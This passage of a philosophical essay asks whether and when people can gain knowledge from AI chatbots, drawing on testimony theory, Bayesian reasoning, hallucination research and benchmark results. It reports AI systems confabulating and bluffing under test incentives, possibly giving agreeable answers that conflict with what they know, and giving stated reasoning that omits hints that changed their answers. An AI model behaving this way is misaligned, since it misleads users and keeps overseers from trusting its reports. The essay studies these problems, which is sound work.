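The step from intelligible words to a rational source is the harder one to apply to language models. Developers train these models to produce intelligible text, so their fluency has an explanation whether or not they are rational. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the models' performance comes from human-like capacities or from shallow pattern matching. The step may hold if the capacities are human-like. If the models only match patterns, the only rational sources are the people who wrote the training text, and they may never have considered the two medicines.

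The step from rationality to truth has a different weakness. Graham uses Alvin Goldman's distinction between processes that are reliable whatever a person already believes and processes, such as deduction and memory, that are reliable only if their inputs are true. To reach true beliefs, people also need accurate perception, and Burge himself later accepted that perception isn't necessarily reliable, even in normal conditions. A model that reasons perfectly also depends on what it has read, so its rationality alone isn't a sign that its outputs are true.

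Burge's account also has an odd consequence for machine text. It requires reliability only in normal conditions, which Graham takes to be those in which people evolved and learned to understand language. For today's adults, those conditions involved listening to other people. An entitlement survives outside normal conditions as long as the hearer has no reason to suspect that conditions have changed. So someone who mistakenly believes a pharmacist wrote a chatbot's warning could be entitled to believe the warning, while someone who knows a chatbot wrote it might not be.

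### Computer proofs

Burge extended his view to machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them all, far more work than any person could follow. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians believed the theorem partly on the empirical premise that carefully written programs are reliable.

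Burge disagreed, and thought people were entitled to accept a computer's printout unless they had reason to think the computer had malfunctioned. He thought the computer, like memory, was a resource that reasoning uses. A mathematician who remembers proving a result last week may rely on her memory without first testing it.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* accepts this for Appel and Haken but not for language models. Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each stage, and it did what they would have done by hand. Suppose instead that a neural network, trained on maps whose answers are known, classified all 1,834 cases correctly. Its record would be strong evidence for the theorem, but nobody could say that it had carried out their reasoning for them. People could still gain the kind of knowledge Burge had in mind if the network wrote out a proof and they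 checked every line with a program they understood.

Burge later gave up part of his view. Graham (2018) reports in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that by 2011 Burge held that what people learn from testimony always rests partly on experience, since they have to see or hear the words. That seems to apply to printouts too, but it doesn't affect default trust, since an entitlement can rest partly on experience. The more serious obstacle for the user in the medicine case is that a chatbot doesn't carry out a procedure the user understands. Without such a procedure, the natural ground for believing the chatbot is its track record, which is what a reductionist would ask for.

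### Fricker and Lackey

Elizabeth Fricker defends local reductionism, a more modest form of reductionism. Hearers needn't show that testimony in general is reliable, but they need grounds for believing this speaker on this subject. That requirement is still hard for small children to meet, as it is in any theory that requires reasons they can cite. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she calls speakers trustworthy if they are sincere and competent, and thinks hearers should judge this by asking what best explains the statement. If a friend reports a flying saucer, she may be joking, mistaken or right, and a hearer who believed her without considering these possibilities would be gullible.

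DuVall argues that people can't assess a chatbot this way. It has no face, tone of voice, or evident motive to lie or be honest, and it answers whether or not it has good grounds. But a hearer can explain a machine's output in other terms. "It answered no because it found this pair in a drug database" is a good explanation, and if it is correct, the answer is probably true. Such explanations require knowledge of the product, which many users don't have, whereas everyone has some practice in judging people.

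Jennifer Lackey thinks both sides have put the whole burden on either the speaker or the hearer. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, she argues that the speaker's statement has to be reliable and the hearer has to have some positive reason to accept it. Her main example against default trust is Sam, who sees an alien drop a book in a forest. The book looks like a diary in English, and according to its first sentence, tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. The claim is true, and the alien is a reliable diarist. But Sam has no idea whether these aliens keep honest diaries, write fiction or use English words in some other sense. Lackey concludes that he shouldn't believe the claim, although he has no specific reason to doubt it.

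Malagutti thinks most anti-reductionists have no good answer to Sam's case. They explain default trust by facts about human societies, such as norms against lying, and Sam can't assume that aliens have them. But Malagutti argues that if hearers need such background information, the view has become a kind of reductionism. Only Burge's argument avoids this, because it depends on reason alone.

A chatbot's user knows more than Sam does. The user knows that people built the chatbot to answer questions in their own language and would lose customers if it were usually wrong. That is a positive reason to believe what it says, though a weak one when the question is about two particular medicines.

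DuVall also applies Lackey's requirement that the surroundings be suitable for receiving reliable testimony. In her example, a visitor to Smithville asks the town's only honest resident which city he is in. He gets a true answer but would have heard a lie from anyone else. DuVall thinks users of language models are in a similar position, because the models have been unreliable on so many topics. The comparison fits someone who downloads the first medical chatbot in a list of bad ones, but not someone whose hospital provides a single system that is accurate about medicines, even if that system is poor at chess.

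### Do the grounds for default trust carry over?

One reason to trust strangers is that they are much like us. DuVall's example is a neighbour who tells you when the fireworks start. You assume she found out in some ordinary way, as you would have, and you have a rough idea of what she might get wrong. A chatbot, by contrast, may answer a hard question about the liver correctly and then confuse two similar brand names, so experience with people is a poor guide to its mistakes.

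DuVall goes further and suggests that thinking about how a model produces its answers may always be a reason to doubt them, since people wouldn't want to trust a process that chooses words by probability. He compares it to a laboratory that makes all its decisions with a magic 8-ball. But people distrust a magic 8-ball because they know its answers have nothing to do with the facts. Training can connect a model's probabilities to the facts, though how well it has done so needs testing.

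Another ground for trust is that people punish liars. Paul Faulkner points out that speakers want to be believed whether or not they are telling the truth, while hearers want only the truth, so hearers need a reason to think speakers will be honest. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, find that reason in social norms. For example, a doctor who misleads a patient can lose her reputation. They argue that generative AI is outside this system.

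Bernard Williams claimed in 1973 that a machine can't be insincere, because if its output doesn't match its internal state, it has broken down. That would make sincerity easier to assume in machines than in people. But a system that has learned to please its users might, without malfunctioning, produce agreeable answers that conflict with the information it has stored.

The company can still face sanctions. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examine whether the law could require providers to build models that tell the truth. They are concerned with "careless speech", plausible and confident answers that contain inaccuracies or misleading references. Such a duty would give companies a motive to reduce errors overall. It would do less to make any single answer reliable than fear of disgrace does for a doctor's answer, because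 nobody at the company decides whether to give that answer.

Training for accuracy might substitute for these grounds. If developers keep the versions of a system that inform people well, informing people is arguably the system's function. Some anti-reductionists explain default trust in people by a similar function. But in criticizing Burge, Graham shows that a thing can have a function and rarely perform it. A rabbit's danger detector may keep enough rabbits alive even if most of its alarms are false.

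A medical chatbot could work like the rabbit's detector. Suppose that 10 of 100 pairs of medicines are dangerous, and that a system trained to prevent harm warns against all 10 and against 30 safe pairs. It does its job, but only a quarter of its warnings are true. Training for accuracy is a good substitute for honesty and competence only to the extent that it succeeds, and users can't tell how well it succeeded just from knowing that the system was trained that way.

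Most recent philosophers have been unwilling to trust AI by default. DuVall concludes that language models fail the reductionist test, the anti-reductionist test and Lackey's test. DuVall also reports that Elizabeth Fricker argued in 2025 that AI systems aren't the kind of thing that can testify. *Can Machines Testify?*, a student paper by Cummins (2026), disputes the assumption that testifiers must be human or even alive. If Cummins is right, AI answers could be testimony, but an anti-reductionist would still have to show that the default entitlement to believe testimony covers AI.

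### Finding reasons to believe a machine

If users can't trust AI by default, they need reasons to trust it, and these are not easy to get. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. *New sources of inaccuracy* warns that the authoritative tone of chatbots' false answers may invite trust.

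Personal experience is the most direct evidence of a system's reliability, but there is rarely enough of it. Suppose a user has checked a dozen answers and found them all correct. A system that is right only 80% of the time would pass a dozen independent checks about 7% of the time, so the user has fairly good evidence that the system is more than 80% accurate on similar questions. But people mostly check answers about train times or their own work, which gives them less evidence about its accuracy on medicines.

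Published tests can cover hundreds of pairs of medicines, and a hospital or regulator can endorse a system after examining it. Both are much better evidence than a dozen checks, but they reach the user as testimony. The user takes the researchers' word for the results and some physician's word for the correct answers. A global reductionist would have to justify trust in this testimony from the user's own observations, a task that Coady thought impossible.

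More moderate views can accept these reasons. Fricker lets adults use what they have learned from others when they assess a new speaker, and an anti-reductionist can believe the researchers unless there is reason for doubt. Someone could therefore trust people by default and machines only on evidence, much of which comes from people. This seems the most reasonable position for now, since the researchers and the hospital, unlike the chatbot, have reputations to lose. It doesn't justify trusting the chatbot if the user learned of the test results only from the chatbot.

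### Two users

Clara and Dan each ask the same system about the two medicines and believe its correct answer. Clara has read a hospital's report that the system was right about 97 of 100 similar pairs. Dan knows he is using an AI system but has never thought about how reliable it is.

A global reductionist would probably find neither belief justified, since Clara can't trace her trust in the hospital back to her own observations. Fricker's view favours Clara, who has good grounds for thinking the system competent on this subject, over Dan, who was gullible even though he was right.

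Clara has reasons of her own, so on Burge's view she doesn't need an entitlement. Dan has an entitlement only if the system counts as a rational source or a resource for reason, and nothing gives him cause for doubt. Malagutti, following Lackey, counts doubts a person ought to have as well as those they do have. A notice under the answer that the system can make mistakes might therefore count against Dan even if he never read it. It would be a weak reason for doubt, though, since pharmacists make mistakes too.

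Lackey's view also favours Clara, but Dan's case depends on his experience with the system. If he has used it for years and would have stopped if it had kept giving him wrong answers, he may have reasons for trusting it that he has never put into words. If this is his first question, he has little more reason for trust than Sam had.

If someone had tampered with Clara's system after the hospital tested it, as happened with Ben's, she would still have the same grounds for her belief. Fricker could therefore still call it reasonable. Lackey would say that neither Clara's belief nor Ben's is justified, because a hearer's good reasons can't make up for an unreliable source.

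## Knowledge from a source that sometimes makes things up

People can learn from a source that sometimes makes mistakes, as they do from pharmacists. But many of an AI system's mistakes are confabulations, false answers that look just like well-founded ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, but someone who saw only one of these answers would have had no warning that it was false.

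### How far a report should raise a belief

Three things determine how far a report should change someone's mind: how likely the claim was beforehand, how likely the source would be to make the report if the claim were true, and how likely it would be to make it if the claim were false. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(*p* | report) = P(report | *p*) × P(*p*) / [P(report | *p*) × P(*p*) + P(report | not *p*) × P(not *p*)]

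P(*p*) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the report, and P(*p* | report) is its probability afterwards. A source might report *p* 90% of the time when *p* is true and 10% of the time when *p* is false. If the prior is 0.5, the source's report raises the probability of *p* to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), which is 0.90. If the prior is 0.02, the same report raises the probability only to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 0.16.

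Counting cases makes the second result easier to believe. Imagine 1,000 pairs of medicines, of which 20 are dangerous. The system warns against 18 of the dangerous pairs and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so only 18 of its 116 warnings are correct. A warning still raises the chance that a pair is dangerous from 2% to about 16%, which is a good reason to ask a pharmacist. When the system labels a pair safe, it is wrong in only 2 of 884 cases, though someone who assumed that every pair was safe would be wrong in only 20 of 1,000.

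The report's strength as evidence depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 9 here. If the ratio is 1, the report should not change anyone's confidence. Ben's tampered system, which is right about medicines half the time, has a ratio of 1 if it answers "no" for half of the dangerous pairs and half of the safe ones.

### Questions with many wrong answers

A low prior makes a yes-or-no answer much less trustworthy because there is only one way to be wrong, so every mistake about a safe pair adds to the false warnings. With open-ended questions, mistakes can be spread over many different answers. Suppose a source gives the right birthday for 90% of people, and its mistakes are scattered evenly over the other 364 dates. The prior for any particular date is 1 in 365, much lower than 0.02. Yet when the source answers "10 September", the probability that it is right is 90%. If the true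 date were something else, the source would have had only about a 1 in 3,640 chance of giving that answer, which makes up for the low prior.

This works only if the mistakes are scattered. Suppose the source is still right 90% of the time, but half of its mistakes are "1 January", perhaps because many databases use that date as a placeholder. Among 36,500 people with evenly spread birthdays, it answers "1 January" correctly for 90 of the 100 people born that day and wrongly for 1,820 others, so that answer is right less than 5% of the time. Wrong answers about medicines could cluster around a popular myth in the same way, so an answer that matches a myth deserves more suspicion than other answers from the same source.

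### What an average hides

A system that is 95% accurate about medicines overall may be 99% accurate on common medicines, which make up nine-tenths of the questions, and 59% accurate on the rest. Someone who asks about a rare medicine and relies on the overall figure will be far too confident, since 59% is only slightly better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

This makes the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised against reliabilism in 1998, harder to avoid. Each of these figures correctly describes the system that answered the user, but for a different class of questions. If the class is as narrow as "this system's answer to this question today", it contains only one answer, and the system's reliability is either 100% or 0%. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified, leaving no reason to distinguish justification from truth.

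Grouping answers by how the system produced them seems right in principle, but users often can't tell whether an answer came from a drug database or from the training text. Hans Reichenbach, who faced a similar problem about probability, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is good practical advice, because a test on 200 pairs of rare medicines is a better guide to another rare pair than a test on 5,000 pairs of every kind. But it is less convincing as an account of justification, because a belief could become justified or unjustified just because somebody published a new test.

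In *Chatbot Epistemology*, Schneider judged that the chatbots of 2024 did not meet reliabilist standards, partly because of their hallucinations. Schneider also argued that such judgments should be made separately for each model. They should probably be made separately for each kind of question too, since one model can meet a standard on questions about common medicines and miss it on questions about rare ones.

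### What it is worth to decline

A system can become more reliable without learning anything new by declining to answer questions it would probably get wrong. If it answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, its answers are 90% accurate. If it instead declines 150 of those questions and gets 830 of the remaining 850 right, the answers it gives are 97.6% accurate.

The careful system gives up 70 right answers to avoid 80 wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, the first system scores 900 − 100*L* and the careful one 830 − 20*L*. The careful one is therefore better whenever *L* is more than 0.875, which means whenever a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. Wrong answers about medicines surely do that much harm, though wrong answers about film trivia may not.

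The same scoring shows when to answer a single question. If a system has probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)*L*, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 requires more than 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 more than 75%, and a penalty of 9 more than 90%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher by the share of questions answered correctly, even though about three quarters of its answers were false.

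### Why models confabulate

False statements in the training text explain some confabulations, but Kalai and colleagues show that the first stage of training would produce errors even from text without any. They turn the model into a judge of statements. It counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. They then consider how often the judge would be wrong on a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the text and half are random errors. The model's own error rate has a lower limit:

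error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

|*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures one way in which the model's probabilities fail to match the text it learned from. Training tends to make δ small. For birthdays |*V*|/|*E*| is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates. So if nothing in the text lets the judge tell the right date from the others, the model will generate wrong ones.

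This explains why models rarely misspell words or misplace capital cities but often invent the kind of detail that appears in only one obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage. The calculation uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once is an estimate of how much one has not seen.

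Confabulation isn't inevitable, though the title of an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), can suggest that it is. A program with a database and a calculator could answer what it can look up or compute and say "I don't know" to everything else. By the formula, a language model that never errs must have a large δ, so its probabilities can't match its training text. Later training can move the probabilities away from that text.

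*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models often still make things up because of how they are tested. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, so even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential tests the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

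Some evidence supports this account. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. People's feedback is another source of pressure besides test scores. *I-CALM* (2026) cites research showing that training on this feedback can amplify overconfident language.

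The argument about rare facts also does not explain invented references, which are among the best-known confabulations. Articles and books usually appear in many places, such as publishers' sites and authors' own pages, so by this argument models should make few errors about them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because a neural network stores exact titles less reliably than a database does.

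### Error rates in late 2026

Error rates depend heavily on the task and on what the tester counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score. At its most thorough setting, it gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. About 87% of its full answers are right.

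The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it is wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model didn't get right. Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all questions wrongly and fails to get about 21% right, so its rate is roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. A low rate is a sign that a model seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but a model that knows very little can achieve it by declining to answer nearly every question.

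Some developers have quickly reduced how often their models bluff. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4. Newer models don't always bluff less, though. Anthropic found that when answering from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

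*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. Some of these failures may not be confabulations, because a model can also fail by declining to answer or by leaving something out.

None of these figures measures the chance that the answer in the medicine case is wrong. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the remaining ones are probably harder than those most people ask, and looking things up can correct errors of recall. The most useful test for that case would use similar pairs of medicines and the same tools that the user's system has.

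### Stated confidence and repeated questions

Users could cope with a fairly high error rate if they could tell which answers to doubt. The obvious way is to ask the system how confident it is in each answer. This works if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

Older models did badly at this. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-4o questions from three sets and had it state its confidence. A user would have learned very little from the stated confidence, which averaged about 92% on all three sets. GPT-4o got 94% of the trivia questions right, 73% of the science questions and, without a worked explanation to help it, 24% of the mathematics questions.

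Kalai and colleagues tested four models from 2025 by telling them, with each SimpleQA question, how much credit they would get for declining to answer. The models declined more often when the credit was higher, but not nearly often enough. All four would have scored higher by declining every question when declining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer (equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong one).

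Repeating the question works better. A system that is making up a birthday will often make up a different one the next time. In the same study, each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, it declined. These are the results when the questions came without any scoring rule:

| Model | One answer: right / wrong | Two answers had to agree: right / wrong |
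|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the share of given answers that were right from 72% to 87%. The rest were still wrong because a model can make the same mistake every time it is asked, for example when it has learned a myth from its training text.

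The method is also much weaker for yes-or-no questions. Two blind guesses at a birthday agree one time in 365, while two at "is it safe?" agree half the time. The user in the medicine case would do better to ask what happens to people who take both medicines, because invented explanations can differ in many ways. The second attempt should be in a new conversation, because otherwise the model is continuing a text that includes its first answer.

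### Could the belief easily have been false?

The user in the medicine case got a true answer, but a belief can be true merely by luck, like that of the person who glanced at the stopped clock. Many philosophers explain what such a belief lacks with a safety condition, versions of which Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended. On this condition, a person knows something only if their belief couldn't easily have been false. The belief must be true in nearly all situations that differ only slightly from the actual one and in which the person forms it in the same way.

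The standard example is a case Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is one. He doesn't know that the area is full of barn fronts with nothing behind them, and that he is looking at the only real barn. His eyesight is good and his belief is true, but he could easily have been looking at a fake. Many philosophers conclude that he doesn't know it is a barn. Others disagree, and Sosa grants him knowledge of a lower grade.

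Someone who gets a true answer from a system that often confabulates may be in Henry's position, but this depends on which false answers they could easily have received. Henry could easily have looked at another building, whereas the user has two particular medicines in hand and was never likely to ask about medieval poetry, so the system's mistakes about poetry don't make the user's belief unsafe. Most systems select their words partly at random, which is a more serious threat to safety. If this system would have answered "yes" in three out of ten attempts at the same question, the user could easily have formed a false belief.

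Safety therefore differs from a high probability of being right. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be almost certain that it will lose, yet many people would hesitate to say that the ticket holder knows it will. Conversely, a system with low average accuracy can answer a common question correctly every time.

Taken literally, though, the safety condition is too easy to meet in the medicine case. Whether two medicines interact is a stable fact about chemistry and the body, so a system that called every pair unsafe would give the user the same true answer about this pair in every similar situation. The user's belief could hardly have been false, but relying on the system would be no better than reading a stopped clock. Defenders of safety usually reply that the condition also covers other beliefs the person could easily have formed in the same way. If the doctor had prescribed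 a slightly different drug that was safe with the first, the user would have wrongly believed the pair was unsafe.

That reply seems right, but it brings back the generality problem, because we have to decide which beliefs the user would have formed "in the same way". The choice matters less in clear cases. If the system consistently tells dangerous pairs of common medicines from safe ones, and the user asks about such a pair, it is reasonable to say the user knows the answer. If the medicine is rare and the system is right about such medicines 59% of the time, the user doesn't know, even when the answer is true.

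The two users may see identical screens. A system that declines to answer when it would otherwise have to guess helps both of them. This is like removing the fake barn fronts from Henry's district, so that people who believe they see a barn are no longer right by luck.

### Is it all bullshit?

Some philosophers think the word "hallucination" is too kind to language models, because it suggests a lapse in a system that normally perceives the truth. Hicks and colleagues argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that language models are always indifferent to truth. They drew on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who want to hide the truth, and bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is and conceal their indifference. As Wyatt explains their view in *Output first*, anything a speaker says with indifference to its truth is bullshit. It is hard bullshit if the speaker means to mislead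 people about what they are up to, and soft bullshit otherwise. Hicks and colleagues hold that language models produce at least the soft kind.

On this view, the correct warning in the medicine case is bullshit too. Gunkel and Coghlan objected in 2025 that the view ignores training for correctness, which seems to make some models track the truth. They also thought it misleading to compare a model with a person who could care about the truth but doesn't. Wyatt adds two examples that seem wrong to treat alike. In one, ChatGPT lists five articles that don't exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws the author had missed.

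Wyatt therefore defines bullshit by the output. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The invented articles are bullshit, but the review isn't. Bullshit doesn't have to be false, as in a case Wyatt takes from Florian Cova, where a waiter describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence".

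This definition separates the good outputs from the bad ones, but it has odd results. Under it, a careful pharmacist's honest mistake may be bullshit, and a lucky guess that helps the customer isn't. It also gives little help to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, because they would first have to find out whether the answer was any good. Wyatt's account of bullshitting is more helpful here. On that account, something is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. One of Wyatt's examples is a model that was trained only on medical articles, has learned never to decline, and is asked what year Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born. A user could recognize that situation in advance. But this is a judgment about reliability, and like any such judgment it requires a choice of class.

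In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes (2025) explains why indifference to truth might prevent people from gaining knowledge. If a friend who always understates his sleep tells you he slept three hours, you can infer that he slept more, but you can infer nothing if he has no idea how long he slept and says three because it sounds low. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, because he would have been just as likely to say three whatever the truth was. Landes thinks people can still learn from bullshit when it prompts them to look for themselves. A gallery visitor might bluff about the village in a Monet, and a companion might then study the painting and see that the remark was right. Landes regards language models as bullshitters because they only predict likely words, and concludes that people should use them for matters they can check.

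But the sleeper's answer is worthless because it doesn't vary with the facts, and an indifferent source's answers can. A thermometer's readings do, although it cares about nothing. In people, indifference is a good sign of unreliability because little else would keep their statements accurate, but training can do this for a machine. If a model answers 79% of hard factual questions correctly and 12% wrongly, its answers must have some connection to the facts. So indifference alone doesn't prevent a model's users from gaining knowledge.

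Indifference does remove a safeguard. People who care about the truth often notice that they are guessing and say so, while a system does this only if it has been trained to. If it hasn't, its answer about an obscure pair of medicines may be no better evidence than the friend's answer of three hours, and a user who believes it and happens to be right has only been lucky.

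## Trusting a source whose workings cannot be inspected

If the user in the medicine case could see how the system reached its answer, they could tell whether it had looked up the medicines or guessed, but hardly any user can see this. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know every part of it that bears on whether to believe the result. He calls it essentially opaque if nobody with that person's abilities could know every such part. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, identify two difficulties. A person may have no access to the steps, or may have access to them but be unable to check them all.

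### Secrecy, training and complexity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three causes of opacity. One is secrecy. For example, Heersmink and colleagues couldn't establish exactly which texts the models behind ChatGPT and Bard had learned from, because the companies hadn't said. Another is the user's lack of training, since most people couldn't read a program's code if they had it. Disclosure would end the secrecy, and a course or a helpful engineer would make up for the lack of training.

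Neither would remove the third cause, complexity. Suppose a model multiplies 100 billion pairs of numbers to produce one word. Someone who checked one multiplication a second without sleeping would need more than 3,000 years for that word. They would then know that the arithmetic was correct, but might still have no idea why the model produced that word. So a language model doesn't seem to fit Humphreys's 2004 claim that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step.

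Customers trust pharmacists without inspecting their brains, which are no easier to follow than the workings of an AI system. A pharmacist can give reasons, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

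So opacity alone can't be a reason to believe pharmacists and not machines. But even without looking inside pharmacists, people know what they studied, which exams they passed and what kinds of mistakes tired people make. Somebody has to gather the equivalent evidence for a machine.

### Reliability without inspection

Durán and Formanek call their account of this evidence computational reliabilism. It applies Goldman's reliabilism to the results of computer programs. They had scientific simulations in mind, and list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

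1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements.
2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result. Durán and Formanek's example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represents individual people.
3. The history of successes and failures with the methods used.
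4. Expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence by itself.

Ordinary reliabilism doesn't require anyone to know that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect researchers who rely on a test to have reasons for thinking it reliable. Those reasons may depend on further tests, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

Much of this carries over to the medicine case. Pharmacologists can compare a system's answers with known interactions, researchers can reword the questions, and a hospital can keep a record of errors, all without looking inside the system. Verification does not carry over. Nobody wrote down a theory of drug interactions for the language model to implement, so there is nothing to check the program against.

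Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, written at Google, hold that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth if it reliably tracks truth. But a high test score may not show that it does. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored about 95% on some 1,850 identity photographs. Durán objects that crime depends on laws and social conditions, and that nothing connected the network to any theory of crime.

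A strict reliabilist could answer that being right 95% of the time is enough, with or without a theory, and that would be fair if the score held for new faces. But without some reason to think that faces reveal convictions, the score more likely reflects some other difference between the two groups of photographs. Background knowledge is therefore part of the evidence that a score will carry over to new cases.

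Whether a person forms beliefs reliably from a machine's output also depends on what they know about the machine. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, imagine a rescue robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may feel certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will look again. Schmidt and Blatt also think that higher stakes require greater reliability, and that most users need certifiers, institutions that test systems against agreed standards.

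### Changed conditions and changed models

A system can pass every test and then fail when it is used somewhere else. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the best judgment of local doctors.

Humphreys also objected that a single very serious error can be reason to stop calling a system reliable, however good its average. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds into its 1996 flight because its speed was too large a number for part of the program to store.

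*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that people should often suspend their verdict instead of revoking it. If a face-recognition system fails on people in surgical masks, its users can stop relying on it for masked faces and keep using it for others, just as people distrust their eyes only in fog. For a serious error that has appeared once, Durán suggests running the program again under similar conditions, because an error that returns is probably systematic, while one that doesn't may have been bad luck.

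Suspending the verdict is sensible, but it requires someone to notice that conditions have changed. A mask is easy to see, but other problems can be harder to spot. In another of Durán's cases, NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán proposes that the people concerned debate and cross-check such outputs. A doctor with the patient's history can do that, but someone using a chatbot alone usually can't.

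Running the program again is less reassuring with chatbots, which choose words partly at random. If a system wrongly calls two medicines safe once in a thousand attempts, a second attempt will almost certainly give the right answer. But if a million people ask, about a thousand will get a wrong answer.

Developers also replace the model behind a product, so the old tests were run on a system that nobody is using. Certifiers can repeat the tests on each new version, and developers can keep a tested version available to hospitals. This is expensive, but it doesn't require inspecting the model's workings.

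Repeated tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, however, and inspection can reveal faults they miss. Durán mentions an image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Tests in which every wolf stood in snow would not have exposed this, but someone who knew that the classifier relied on snow could have predicted that it would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, likewise treats a device's internal features as indispensable to its reliability. Schmidt and Blatt accept part of this and want certifiers to receive a description of a system's main components and the problems its developers foresee.

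### Does the stated reasoning match what produced the answer?

Asking the system how it reached its answer would be much easier than inspecting its workings. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. They often test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. For example, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) asked a model whether the author of a forum post had behaved badly, with and without a sentence reporting that an expert thought the author had not.

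*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such experiments. In one, the right answer to every multiple-choice example was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In a 2025 experiment that put a suggested answer in the question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

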